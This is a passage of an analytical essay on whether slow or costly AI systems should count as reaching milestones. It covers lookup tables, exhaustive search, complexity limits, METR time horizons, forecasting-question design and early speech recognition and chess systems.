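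A limit on time alone would not exclude this machine, which might reply faster than a person if one ignores the time that signals need to cross such a large store. The problem is its size, since Aaronson notes that physics seems to allow at most about 10^122 bits in any process that anyone could observe. A table of every possible 405-bit message, which is about 50 characters in the usual computer encoding, would have about that many entries. Storing only sensible conversations would extend the length to only about 400 characters, or 70 words, because English has roughly one bit of information per character.

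*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) calls such a table a kind of cheating, because all the computation is done beforehand and the program only has to look up the stored results. A sensible limit therefore has to cover memory as well as time. It probably also has to cover some, but not all, of the preparation, since people too need years of schooling before they can do skilled work.

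*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block's paper, disputes his conclusion. It argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than the nature of its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. We can reject exhaustive search as a chess player without settling that dispute, because an observer can see that it never moves.

Aaronson discusses an argument that puts more weight on a program's size. The philosopher John Searle argued that a program could pass a conversation test without understanding anything. Many critics replied that this seems plausible only if we imagine the program as something like a giant lookup table. They argued that a compact, efficient program that passed the same test would need concepts and an ability to learn and reason, because otherwise nobody could explain how such a small program passed. If the critics are right, two programs could give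 identical answers even though only the efficient one thinks.

Aaronson called this reply "extremely interesting" but was "reluctant to take a position" on it. He made a more modest claim against the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that computers cannot match human understanding. Aaronson argued that some program could in principle pass any conversation test of limited length, because a table of conversations is finite. Anyone who thinks that machines can't pass must therefore argue that passing would take too much time, memory or programming. This claim is enough for the question of milestones, because if a machine with unlimited resources could pass any finite test, passing is informative only when resources are limited.

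### Three places to draw the line

A limit could be a fixed slowdown factor, a condition on how running time grows with the size of the problem, or a requirement that somebody could physically run the system. The table applies each limit to a system 1,000 times slower than a person, to exhaustive search for perfect chess, and to Block's machine.

| Limit | 1,000 times slower | Exhaustive search | Block's machine |
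|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed slowdown factor | Depends on the number chosen | Fails | Passes |
| Growth of running time | Passes if the factor stays at 1,000 | Fails, if the board can grow | Passes, unless memory counts too |
| Physically possible to run | Passes on most tasks | Fails | Fails |

The limit could be a fixed slowdown factor relative to a person. A limit of 100 would exclude the slow system, whose factor is 1,000, and a limit of 10,000 would admit it, but either number seems hard to justify for every task. At a factor of 1,000, a reply that takes a person one second takes 17 minutes, an hour's work takes six weeks, and a year's project takes a thousand years. The result would also depend on the hardware, since on chips 20 times as fast the same program would have a factor of 50 and meet the limit of 100.

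Exhaustive search would exceed any time limit that people would seriously propose for a whole game of chess. But on a puzzle where White must force checkmate in two moves, it checks only about 27,000 lines and finishes instantly. For checkmate in ten moves, it must check about 10^28 lines, which would take the imaginary machine more than 300 years. A single factor cannot describe a program like this, because what matters is how fast its work increases with the number of moves.

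Theorists usually call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial, such as *n*² or *n*³, where *n* is the size of the problem. They call it inefficient if the time grows exponentially, like 2^*n*. When *n* goes from 10 to 100, *n*² rises from 100 to 10,000, while 2^*n* rises from about a thousand to about 10^30. A limit based on growth has the advantage of hardly depending on the machine, since faster chips don't change the type of growth.

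But a polynomial time limit also ignores every constant multiplier. If a person's own time grows polynomially, a system that always takes 1,000 times as long passes, and so does one that always takes 10^98 times as long, even though the second would never finish anything.

The rule also can't be applied directly to ordinary chess, because the board has one size and exhaustive search therefore takes a fixed, though enormous, amount of work. To apply it, one has to imagine larger and larger boards. Aaronson cites a 1981 proof that perfect play then takes exponential time, so the rule excludes every perfect player, not just those that use exhaustive search.

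Even when problem size varies, how fast a method's step count grows can be a misleading guide to whether the method is practical. Aaronson compares an exponential method that takes 1.00000001^*n* steps with a polynomial one that takes *n*^10,000. For *n* = 1,000, the exponential method needs about one step and the polynomial one needs 10^30,000. Such cases are rare, and he points out that polynomial methods have usually turned out to be the practical ones.

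However, some useful programs take exponential time on their worst inputs. In *3-SAT*, a computer has to decide whether all the conditions on a list can hold together. Each condition specifies true or false for three statements and is met if at least one of them matches. With *n* statements in total, there are 2^*n* combinations of true and false. Engineers rely on programs that solve large problems of this type, but Aaronson describes how such programs can keep trying arrangements almost endlessly when asked to put 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with no sharing, which a person can see is impossible.

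An even stronger example came in October 2026, when OpenAI published a method for 3-SAT and similar problems whose running time grows more slowly than any true exponential. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the paper's own settings to calculate how large an input must be before the method does anything cleverer than try every combination. The version with the best growth needs 2^131,071 statements and conditions, a number with more than 39,000 digits. On any input that fits into a computer's memory, the method is an exhaustive search. A rule that excluded only exponential growth would still admit it. Fortnow and Gasarch expect that no version of it will ever beat the programs engineers already use.

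One possible limit is to count only programs that somebody could physically run. This limit covers time, memory and energy together, so it excludes exhaustive search for chess and Block's machine. It allows exhaustive search for noughts and crosses, because there are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill the board and a computer can check them all in less than a second. That seems right, because such a program plays perfectly.

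The difficulty is that "could" leaves open how much hardware the machine may use. If it may use all the matter in the universe, perfect chess might pass after all, by Hutter's remark. Whether a program passes on today's computers depends on how much somebody would pay. A program that needed every data centre on Earth for 30 years to answer one exam question would pass, although nobody would run it.

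A stricter version requires a finished run, meaning that the system was given the task and completed it. This seems the best minimum of the options here because it needs no arbitrary number or theory of growth, and the time taken can be recorded beside the result. A proof that took a machine three years would count, but perfect chess by exhaustive search would not. The drawback is that a capable system gets no credit until somebody pays to run it.

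### What an impractical method can show

One reply is that even a hopelessly slow method can be an advance, because it shows that the task is possible. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a chess-playing automaton must have a person hidden inside, partly because he thought that no pure machine could play chess. There was a person inside, but exhaustive search shows that a machine can play chess. Aaronson uses the table of conversations in the same way, to show that passing a conversation test is possible in principle.

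The reply is correct, but it describes a different achievement with a different date. By 1950 people knew that a machine could in principle play perfect chess, but no machine has done it yet. A forecaster can record the two events separately.

We can also know that a task is possible without knowing whether a practical method exists, or whether anyone could find it. Aaronson passes on a suggestion from the mathematician Gil Kalai that there might be an efficient program that converses like a person, but that finding it might take an exponential amount of work. In that case a computer could simulate a human brain efficiently, but people might never be able to write the program.

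AIXI is also useful as a theoretical idea, much as a frictionless surface is in physics. Hutter argues that because its definition is exact, researchers can use it to study how very intelligent agents would behave, for example whether an agent that seeks only reward would copy itself or try to improve itself.

### How certain "cannot be made fast" is

An alternative to a time limit is to exclude only the slow systems that could never become fast, but that requires knowing which ones those are. A chess program that follows every line of play will always be slow, because the rules fix the number of lines. But another program might do the same task in a different way. Showing that the task itself cannot be done fast requires ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

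For 3-SAT, many researchers relied on an unproven assumption, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. Under this hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest problems with *n* statements, where *c* is some fixed number above zero. Researchers derived many other limits from it. For example, if the hypothesis is true, no method for finding *k* people in a network who all know each other can do much better than checking every group of *k*.

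The hypothesis is false. According to Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, the main part of the running time of OpenAI's method is

2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)),

where O allows for a constant multiplier. The exponent still grows, but more slowly than *cn* for any fixed *c*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. The limits that people had derived from the hypothesis may still be true, but they have lost that support.

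Two similar beliefs were disproved the same month, one about 3SUM (finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero) and the other about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) includes a note written two years earlier about why people thought the known methods were close to the best possible. The main reason was that many people had looked for much faster methods and failed, though the note includes the caveat that this "is not mathematical evidence". *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) then lowered the exponent in the running time for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, that change by itself would save about 1% of the steps.

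Mathematicians can sometimes prove that no faster method exists, at least for a particular kind of machine. In October 2026 OpenAI found a way to multiply two *n* × *n* tables of numbers in about *n*^2.25 steps. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI proved that any method built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least *n*^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. The proof does not cover methods that work directly on the bits of the numbers, so one of those could still be faster.

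The most famous question of this kind, *P versus NP*, is still open. It is whether a computer can find answers in polynomial time for every problem whose answers it can check in polynomial time. In November 2026, a proof settled an algebraic version of the question by showing that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute a formula called the permanent. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, call the proof the year's most important result in the field so far. Most theorists expect a similar answer to P versus NP.

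The refutation in October does not bring fast methods for all such problems much closer. It offers no faster method for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of *n* cities. The best methods still take roughly 2^*n* steps, because translating the problem into 3-SAT creates so many extra statements that the saving disappears. A forecaster who had dismissed some slow system because of the Exponential Time Hypothesis would have lost that reason in October 2026, although the system would have been no faster.

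## What definitions of AI milestones require of speed

A machine reaches one milestone when it first completes a task, at any speed. People who forecast AI often mean a later one, which may be speed parity, cost parity, or *wide use*, when machines do a large share of the work that people used to do. "Human-level AI" can stand for any of the four, and the choice can move a forecast by years.

### Four dates for one invented system

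Suppose a skilled accountant needs 40 hours to audit a small company's books and charges $2,000. In March 2030 an AI system completes such an audit equally well for the first time. It takes 2,000 hours (nearly twelve weeks) and $100,000 of computing, 50 times the accountant's time and fee. Each year after that, engineers halve the time and cut the cost by three-quarters. But the law still requires an accountant's signature and most firms are slow to change, so AI doesn't carry out half of all such audits until 2040.

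| Threshold | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|
| First success | One audit as good as the accountant's, at any speed or price | March 2030 |
| Cost parity | $2,000 or less | December 2032 |
| Speed parity | 40 hours or less | October 2035 |
| Wide use | Half of all such audits | 2040 |

Four forecasters who foresaw all of this perfectly could still predict that AI would audit at human level in 2030, 2032, 2035 and 2040, if each used a different definition of "human level". The average of their answers would be 2034, but none of the four definitions is first met in that year.

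The thresholds could come in another order. For example, clients who don't mind waiting might buy cheap, slow audits in large numbers before the machine works as fast as a person.

Speed parity also depends on whether one counts hours worked or calendar time. The accountant's 40-hour audit takes a working week, while the machine also runs at night and at weekends, so it can work 168 hours in a week. It matches the accountant in calendar time in September 2033, when its audit takes 168 hours, and in hours worked two years later, when its audit takes 40.

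### Limits on time

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed treating AGI as a scale instead of a single point. Ngo calls a system a *t*-AGI if it outperforms most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-minute AGI would outperform most experts who have a minute per task, and a one-month AGI would outperform most who have a month.

The time allowance applies to the experts. The definition doesn't state how long the machine may take, so it can be read in two ways. The strict reading gives the machine the same time as the experts, which requires speed parity, while the generous reading sets no time limit and requires only a first success. If audits were typical of all cognitive work, the invented system would become roughly a 40-hour AGI in 2030 on the generous reading and in 2035 on the strict one.

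Turing's conversation test is harder for a slow machine. Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. At a slowdown factor of 72, a reply that takes a person ten seconds would take the machine twelve minutes, so the test would end before the first reply. A longer test would allow more replies, but the delays would reveal which one is the machine. People who bet on such a test therefore need to agree on how long the judge must wait for an answer, as well as how long the conversation lasts.

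Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in "practically every field", from science to social skills. The definition sets no minimum speed, but Bostrom mentioned speed when explaining what it excludes. He wrote that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, partly because they are not intellects and partly because they do much worse than a human brain in many fields. For instance, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

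The scientific community struggles to hold a conversation partly because it is slow and partly because it has no single voice. A brilliant machine that took a week over each reply would still have much the same problem. It could excel at scientific creativity and be hopeless at most social skills, and the phrase "practically every field" doesn't specify how many such failures are allowed.

The same paper shows how a forecast can assume speed parity without mentioning it. Bostrom estimated that simulating a brain might take as few as 10^14 operations a second, and that the best supercomputers would reach that rate between 2004 and 2008. But a simulation needs that rate only to keep pace with a living brain. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 managed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. If anybody had known how to write the program, that machine could have done the same arithmetic about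 67 times more slowly. (It would probably have run short of memory, because slowing a program down doesn't make it smaller.)

Designers of benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers compare AI systems, limit how long a system may work or how many steps it may take. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) describes Vibe Code Bench, in which a model has up to five hours or 1,000 turns to build a web application from a short description. In *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026), the AI may take at most 500 steps on each of 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim. These tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours.

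A limit on steps hardly restricts speed. A system that takes a second per step uses up its 500 steps in about eight minutes, while one that takes a minute per step needs more than eight hours. Their slowdown factors relative to the typical human time are 0.09 and 5.2, yet they could get the same score. XLANG Lab did include some tasks in which the screen changes between when the system looks at it and when it acts. A slow system is at a disadvantage on these tasks because it may respond to something that has already gone.

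### Conditions on cost and use

A survey might ask researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This wording requires machines to cost less than humans. It requires them to match human speed only if the respondent thinks an audit that arrives twelve weeks late can't be better than one that arrives on time.

Malo and colleagues use a cost condition to study whether organisations will write their own software with AI instead of buying it. They count a piece of work as within the *software substitution frontier* if

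cost of building + Δ < cost of buying,

where Δ covers things that are hard to price, such as convenience and trust. The cost of building includes writing the software, checking it, moving over to it, running it, maintaining it and an allowance for failures. More capable AI may make the writing cheaper, but Malo and colleagues leave open whether it lowers the costs of checking, maintenance and failure.

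These extra costs can delay cost parity considerably. If an accountant at $50 an hour had to spend 30 hours checking each of the machine's audits, only $500 would remain for computing. The invented system would then reach cost parity in December 2033, a year later than in the table.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say a *Superhuman AI Researcher* arrives roughly when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have the world's best human team without AI. They expect this in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The definition doesn't specify speed or price, but a company making this choice would weigh both. It could accept automated researchers with a slowdown factor of 10 if it could afford enough copies and the research could be split among them. The milestone doesn't require a company to actually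 dismiss anyone, so it could come well before automated researchers are widely used.

One milestone in Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* does require speed. AI reaches it for a particular job when it is visibly displacing the people who do that job. The essay acknowledges that this sign will often come late, because regulation and general friction keep companies from using AI that can already do the work, and that it will sometimes be false, because a company has adopted AI too early. Jobs also change as AI takes over parts of them. In the essay's example, open requests for changes to free software, AI will deal with whatever requests it can, so the share of the remaining ones that it can handle will always be close to zero, however capable it becomes.

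| Definition | Limit on the machine | Nearest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo's *t*-AGI | Not stated | First success or speed parity |
| Turing's forecast | Must converse for five minutes | Speed parity in conversation |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Must keep pace in fields that demand it | Speed parity in some fields |
| Vibe Code Bench | Five hours or 1,000 turns | First success, within a limit |
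| OSWORLD 2.0 | 500 steps | First success, within a limit |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Whatever a company would accept | A mixture of speed and cost parity |
| Software substitution frontier | Must cost less than buying | Cost parity |
| Displacement of workers | None | Wide use |

Second Thoughts also suggests that a good milestone should be clear and easy to check, indicate a real effect on the economy and society, measure the thing of interest directly, and exclude successes that meet only the letter of the definition. These aims can conflict, because a first success is the easiest threshold to check, while wide use is the best evidence of a real effect.

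### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a widely shared chart that measures AI ability in minutes or hours. These figures show how long a human expert takes to complete tasks, though readers may mistake them for how long the AI takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the measurement works.

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
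2. It runs the AI system six times on each task, up to a limit on tokens and time, and notes how often it succeeds.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time.
4. It finds the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%. This is the system's *50% time horizon*.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of the human time, and one way to write it is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*).

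Here *p* is the chance that the AI succeeds, *t* is the time a human expert needs, *H* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *H* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the AI has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task that takes an expert 3 hours and a 20% chance on one that takes 48.

The formula does not include the time the AI spends, so two systems that succeed on the same tasks have the same horizon, even if one takes ten minutes per task and the other takes ten hours. A slow system can therefore have a long horizon. Of the four thresholds, the horizon is closest to first success, but it also requires a certain success rate.

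In practice, the limit on each run would exclude a very slow system. At a slowdown factor of 72, one attempt at a 16-hour task would take 48 days, while METR expects to finish all of its roughly 1,000 runs in about a day if nothing breaks.

According to METR, though, AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions and look fewer things up. METR doesn't publish exact times, which depend heavily on who runs the model and how. Requiring AI to be at least as fast as people would therefore probably change few verdicts for most of the work METR tests. It would matter more for a system that has only just become able to do the hardest tasks.

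The horizon has grown quickly.

| System | When the figure appeared | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

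METR changed its set of tasks twice over this period, so the rows are not strictly comparable. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives the figure for o3 and reports that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the newest figure and reports a doubling time of 3.6 months. The horizon grows about threefold in a year at the older rate and about tenfold at the newer one.

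The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR had few long tasks, and the human times for many of them were guessed instead of measured. The set of 228 tasks it moved to in January 2026 had only 31 that took eight hours or more (METR, 2026). For later models, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. METR (2026) also calculated in March that other reasonable choices of curve would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and could double the 80% horizons.

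ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the human times, which METR had treated as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

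METR also warns against reading the horizon as a statement about jobs. Its experts came to each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one a new employee could do in two hours, and someone who knew the project might be quicker. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can score most of the results. AI does worse on messier work. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

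Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style time horizon estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published on work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap concerns which tasks AI can do reliably and is little evidence of how fast it does them. Adding a strict speed requirement to METR's measure would therefore not fix the problem Naam describes.

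### Why a slow success might count

A slow system that finishes a task shows that a workable method exists. This is better evidence than exhaustive search offers for chess, since nobody can run that search to completion. Engineers then know that the task is possible with roughly the means they have, and can look for ways to do it faster.

A single success may be a fluke, or may owe little to the ability that people cared about. Second Thoughts mentions *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book that a simple program called Racter wrote in 1984. Taken literally, the milestone "the first book by a computer" was reached more than forty years ago, but probably nobody would have published the book if a person had written it. A forecaster can deal with this by requiring several successes on tasks that somebody else has chosen. A speed requirement is unnecessary and wouldn't have helped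 in this case, because Racter's problem was not slowness.

Slow successes also give early warning. A government that starts thinking about retraining auditors only after AI has displaced most of them has started too late. In the invented example, first success comes ten years before wide use and almost three years before cost parity. Real warning periods may be shorter. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40. By early March, with Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, Cotra already thought the forecast was much too conservative, and by November the longest horizon was about a working week. Progress this fast is a good reason to choose an early threshold.

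However, an early warning is only useful if the later event follows, and a system could stay slow or expensive for decades. Early milestones would then produce false alarms. Their usefulness depends on how reliably speed follows a first success, which is a question for evidence, not definitions. A forecaster who is unsure can date the first success and estimate the delay separately.

The case for counting slow systems is probably strongest for work without a deadline. A proof is just as valid if a machine took three months to find it. Even without a deadline, though, delay usually matters to someone. If a new drug arrives five years later, patients go untreated for those five years, and a company that takes too long over a design may lose the market to a rival. Such delays make the result less valuable, sometimes much less, but seldom worthless. This supports recording the time taken alongside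 the result more than it supports refusing to count the result.

### Why it might not

Some work is worthless if it is late, such as interpreting a meeting an hour behind the speaker. Speed also matters to some extent in office work. In OSWORLD 2.0, new messages can arrive while the AI is working and change what it has to do, and a slower AI has to handle more of these changes.

But a milestone for real-time work already includes a speed requirement. A system that can't keep up with speech has failed at simultaneous interpreting, whatever the general rule about slow systems, so a separate speed condition is unnecessary. The objection works only against broad milestones such as "every cognitive task", which include real-time work. A system that did all such tasks except those with a deadline would miss the milestone, and people could reasonably feel that it failed to capture something important.

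Economists and employers complain instead that a slow and expensive system changes nothing for them. At $100,000 and twelve weeks per audit, the invented system would not put any accountants out of work. Forecasters who want to predict effects on employment or prices should choose cost parity or wide use as their milestone.

Even then, speed parity would be a poor choice as a milestone. A slow but cheap system can take over work that can wait, because its owner can run many copies at once. Cost parity doesn't immediately lead to wide use either. Malo and colleagues found that the length of programming tasks that AI could do had doubled about every 129 days since 2023. In an international survey with 1,719 responses, 32% of respondents reported that their organisation had forgone at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with AI. But over the same period, purchased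 software's share of American investment rose. Slow code-writing by AI was probably not what held back a broader change.

The objection that seems hardest to answer concerns money. If there is no limit on spending, a company can buy a milestone by making thousands of attempts, or by letting a model write for weeks, and then announce the one result that worked. Comparisons between systems also become unclear. In XLANG Lab's tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks at its highest setting, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 levelled off near 13% but used less than a fifth as many tokens. Which did better depends on what the tokens are worth to the user. (Both companies have since released stronger models.)

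A spending cap would make comparisons fairer, so prizes and benchmarks have good reason to set one. It has a drawback for milestones, because prices change. A cap that excludes a program one year may admit the same program two years later, even though its abilities haven't improved. It seems better to count the expensive result and publish its full cost, including failed attempts, so that readers can see how far it is from being useful.

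On balance, a slow system should get credit only for a first success. Most of the objections are really to calling that success "human-level" without saying how much it cost and how long it took.

### What a forecasting question should specify

Anyone writing a question for a forecasting site has to choose among the thresholds in advance, because people with money or reputation at stake will argue over anything left unclear. "Will AI be able to audit a small company's books by 2034?" leaves almost everything unspecified. A better version might ask whether, before 1 January 2034, an AI system will audit 50 small companies chosen at random, produce at least 45 audits that independent accountants accept, and spend no more than 168 hours and $2,000 on each.

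Even that version needs more detail. The $2,000 could cover computing alone or also the time people spend checking. The 168 hours could run from the request to the finished audit, or exclude time when the system is waiting for documents. The author should also state whether one audit may use a thousand copies of the system working together, since that changes both figures. If the question compares the system with people, the author has to specify which people. A newly hired accountant may need twice as long as one who has handled the same company for years, so the slowdown factor would be half as large when measured against the new hire.

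The number of attempts a system needs affects both its speed and its cost. Suppose a system produces an acceptable audit half the time, at $1,000 an attempt. If the failures are random and somebody can recognise them at no cost, an acceptable audit takes two attempts on average, which doubles the time and brings the cost to $2,000. But failures are often not random. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Further attempts would help only with the tasks that had mixed results.

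A forecasting question should cover either what a system can do or how widely people use it. If the author cares about both, it is better to write two questions. It is also better to write two questions about speed, one with a time limit and one without. The difference between the forecasts would show how long forecasters expect the slow stage to last.

Finally, the author has to name who will decide the answer and say what happens if nobody runs the test. This is a problem for questions that depend on METR's chart, because METR has limited capacity, publishes some results long after a model's release and skips some models. One version of its page gave no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A question about the longest horizon on the chart could therefore resolve as "no" even though a public model had already passed the threshold.

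## Whether AI systems were slow when they first succeeded

A forecaster who dates first success and speed parity separately needs to estimate the usual gap between them. One view is that there is no gap, because AI systems already work faster than people when they first succeed at a task. Readers of *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argued with Erdil about this in the comments in early 2024.

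### The exchange under Erdil's post

As far as one reader knew, whenever AI had managed to do a task at all, it had done it far faster than humans. Computers that could only do arithmetic were already much faster at it than people. Whatever the quality of AI's text and pictures, it produced them much faster than writers and artists did.

A second reader asked for counterexamples and could not think of a system that was better than people but slower. Chess and Go programs won at every usual time limit, with the possible exception of correspondence games. Robots were usually much slower than people at physical tasks, but they were mostly worse at them too.

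Erdil replied that counterexamples were easy to find, and that the rule was true only because people say AI "can" do a task once it beats the best humans at human speed. Before AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading professional in 2016, Go programs played like good amateurs. Erdil thought people could just as well have said then that computers had mastered Go but played it very slowly, though nobody did. He thought those programs would have needed a great deal of extra time to beat the best players, but far less than exhaustive search would take.

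If he is right, the record cannot show that AI is fast when it first succeeds, because it leaves out systems that might have succeeded with more time.

Erdil also objected that "far faster" covers very different ratios. A fast typist writes about one word a second, and he put a language model at around 20. At multiplying two ten-digit numbers, a computer is more like ten billion times faster than a person. Since the computer's lead is so much smaller in writing than in arithmetic, it might be smaller still on harder work. Engineers could make a model write faster by giving it fewer layers, but it would write worse.

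He did accept one falsifiable version of the rule, which is that the extra computation AI needs to match the best people may fall so steeply that a system goes from much slower than people to much faster in a short time. Another reader suggested a version limited to machine learning, in which any system that reaches human level at a task can also do it significantly faster than a human. That would exclude hand-written search programs such as Deep Blue.

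### When both sides get more time

Erdil's own counterexample was chess in 1997, when programs on home computers could match the best players only with far more time per move. The second reader pointed out that people also play better with more time. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, they find the few lines of play that matter and follow them a long way. Programs of that period searched many more positions, and the number of positions multiplies with every move they look ahead. So a program that is behind when both sides have three minutes may be further behind when both have three days. Extra time also doesn't help a search that has run out of memory, and a home computer of 1997 might have had only 16 megabytes.

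Erdil and the reader were partly answering different questions. Erdil fixed the human's time and asked how much more time the machine would need, which is the slowdown factor. The reader gave both the same time and asked which would win. As Erdil noted, a person slowed down tenfold would lose to their normal self at any equal time limit, so a machine that loses to a human given the same time may only be slow.

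The reader's point does affect how large the slowdown factor is. Suppose that a program is *D* rating points behind a person when both have three minutes a move, and that each doubling of thinking time adds *m* points to the program's strength and *h* points to the person's. If the person's time then doubles *n* times, the program needs a slowdown factor of

2^((*D* + *n*(*h* − *m*)) / *m*)

to play as well. Take a program that is 350 points behind and gains 50 with each doubling. Against a person with three minutes it needs seven doublings, a factor of 128. Now let the person's time double ten times, to about two days a move, and suppose people gain 60 points per doubling. The gap widens to 450 points and the factor rises to 512. If people gained only 40 points per doubling, the factor would fall to 32 instead. Nobody in the exchange offered a measurement of *h*, so the argument shows what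 could happen in long games without showing that it did.

The second reader also complained that giving only the machine unlimited time changes the task. This repeats the objection about exhaustive search, and requiring a finished run answers it. Speech recognition has an early case that meets this requirement.

### Speech recognition

Speech-understanding researchers set a numerical target in advance that included speed. Reddy writes in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that in 1971 a group of scientists recommended a five-year programme, which ARPA, the American defence research agency, went on to fund. They wanted a system that accepted connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words on a restricted subject, and got the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. It was to run in "a few times real-time" on a computer that carried out 100 million instructions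 a second. Reddy converts this to about 300 million instructions for each second of speech, so the system could take about three seconds to process each second of speech, on a computer much faster than most laboratories had.

Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University built a series of systems. Counting instructions makes it possible to compare their speeds regardless of which computer each one used.

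| System | First shown | Millions of instructions per second of speech | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay-I | June 1972 | 3 to 15 | 69% of sentences, 45% of words |
| Dragon | April 1974 | 14 to 50 | 51% of sentences |
| Harpy | September 1976 | 28 | 3% of words |

The test tasks varied, so the error rates give only a rough comparison. Dragon was more accurate than Hearsay-I but about five to ten times slower, because it examined every possible path through a network of permitted sentences. Harpy used a similar network but, at each step, kept only the best interpretation and a few close behind it, a method now called beam search. It also combined its knowledge of grammar, words and pronunciation in advance rather than while listening. Reddy calls this one of the few examples in AI of added knowledge making a system faster as well as more accurate. It seems to fit McCarthy's view that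 a slow program is a sign that its designers are missing something.

Harpy met the target, with 5% errors in meaning and a tenth of the computation allowed. The hypothetical computer, running 100 million instructions a second, would easily have kept up with a speaker. A machine running one million a second, roughly the speed of a good laboratory computer at the time, would have needed 28 seconds for each second of speech. Reddy confirms that the group's systems usually responded slower than real time. At the $5 per sentence he gives for Harpy, no office would have replaced a typist with it.

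Harpy was slow when it first reached this milestone, but within about a year a colleague of Reddy's had a version running faster than real time on several tasks, using an experimental computer that combined many processors.

But Harpy was far below human level. It understood 1,011 words in requests to a document library, and it relied on sound patterns fitted to each speaker. On spoken digits, its error rate rose from 2% to 7% when it used general patterns with 20 speakers, and to 11% over the telephone. Some of these restrictions remained until 1988, when the Sphinx system, also from Carnegie Mellon, recognised about 1,000 words in real time from people it had not heard before, according to Soniox's *A brief history of speech recognition*. Murveit's *Real-Time Speech Recognition Systems* reports that in 1989 the research institute SRI was still designing a prototype with four special-purpose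 chips to recognise 3,000 to 9,000 words. Real time became hard to reach again each time researchers enlarged the task, so the date of speed parity depends on which speech recognition task is meant.

### Chess

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 under normal tournament time limits, so its slowdown factor was no higher than 1. It needed a supercomputer with 480 chips designed only for chess, which together examined about 200 million positions a second.

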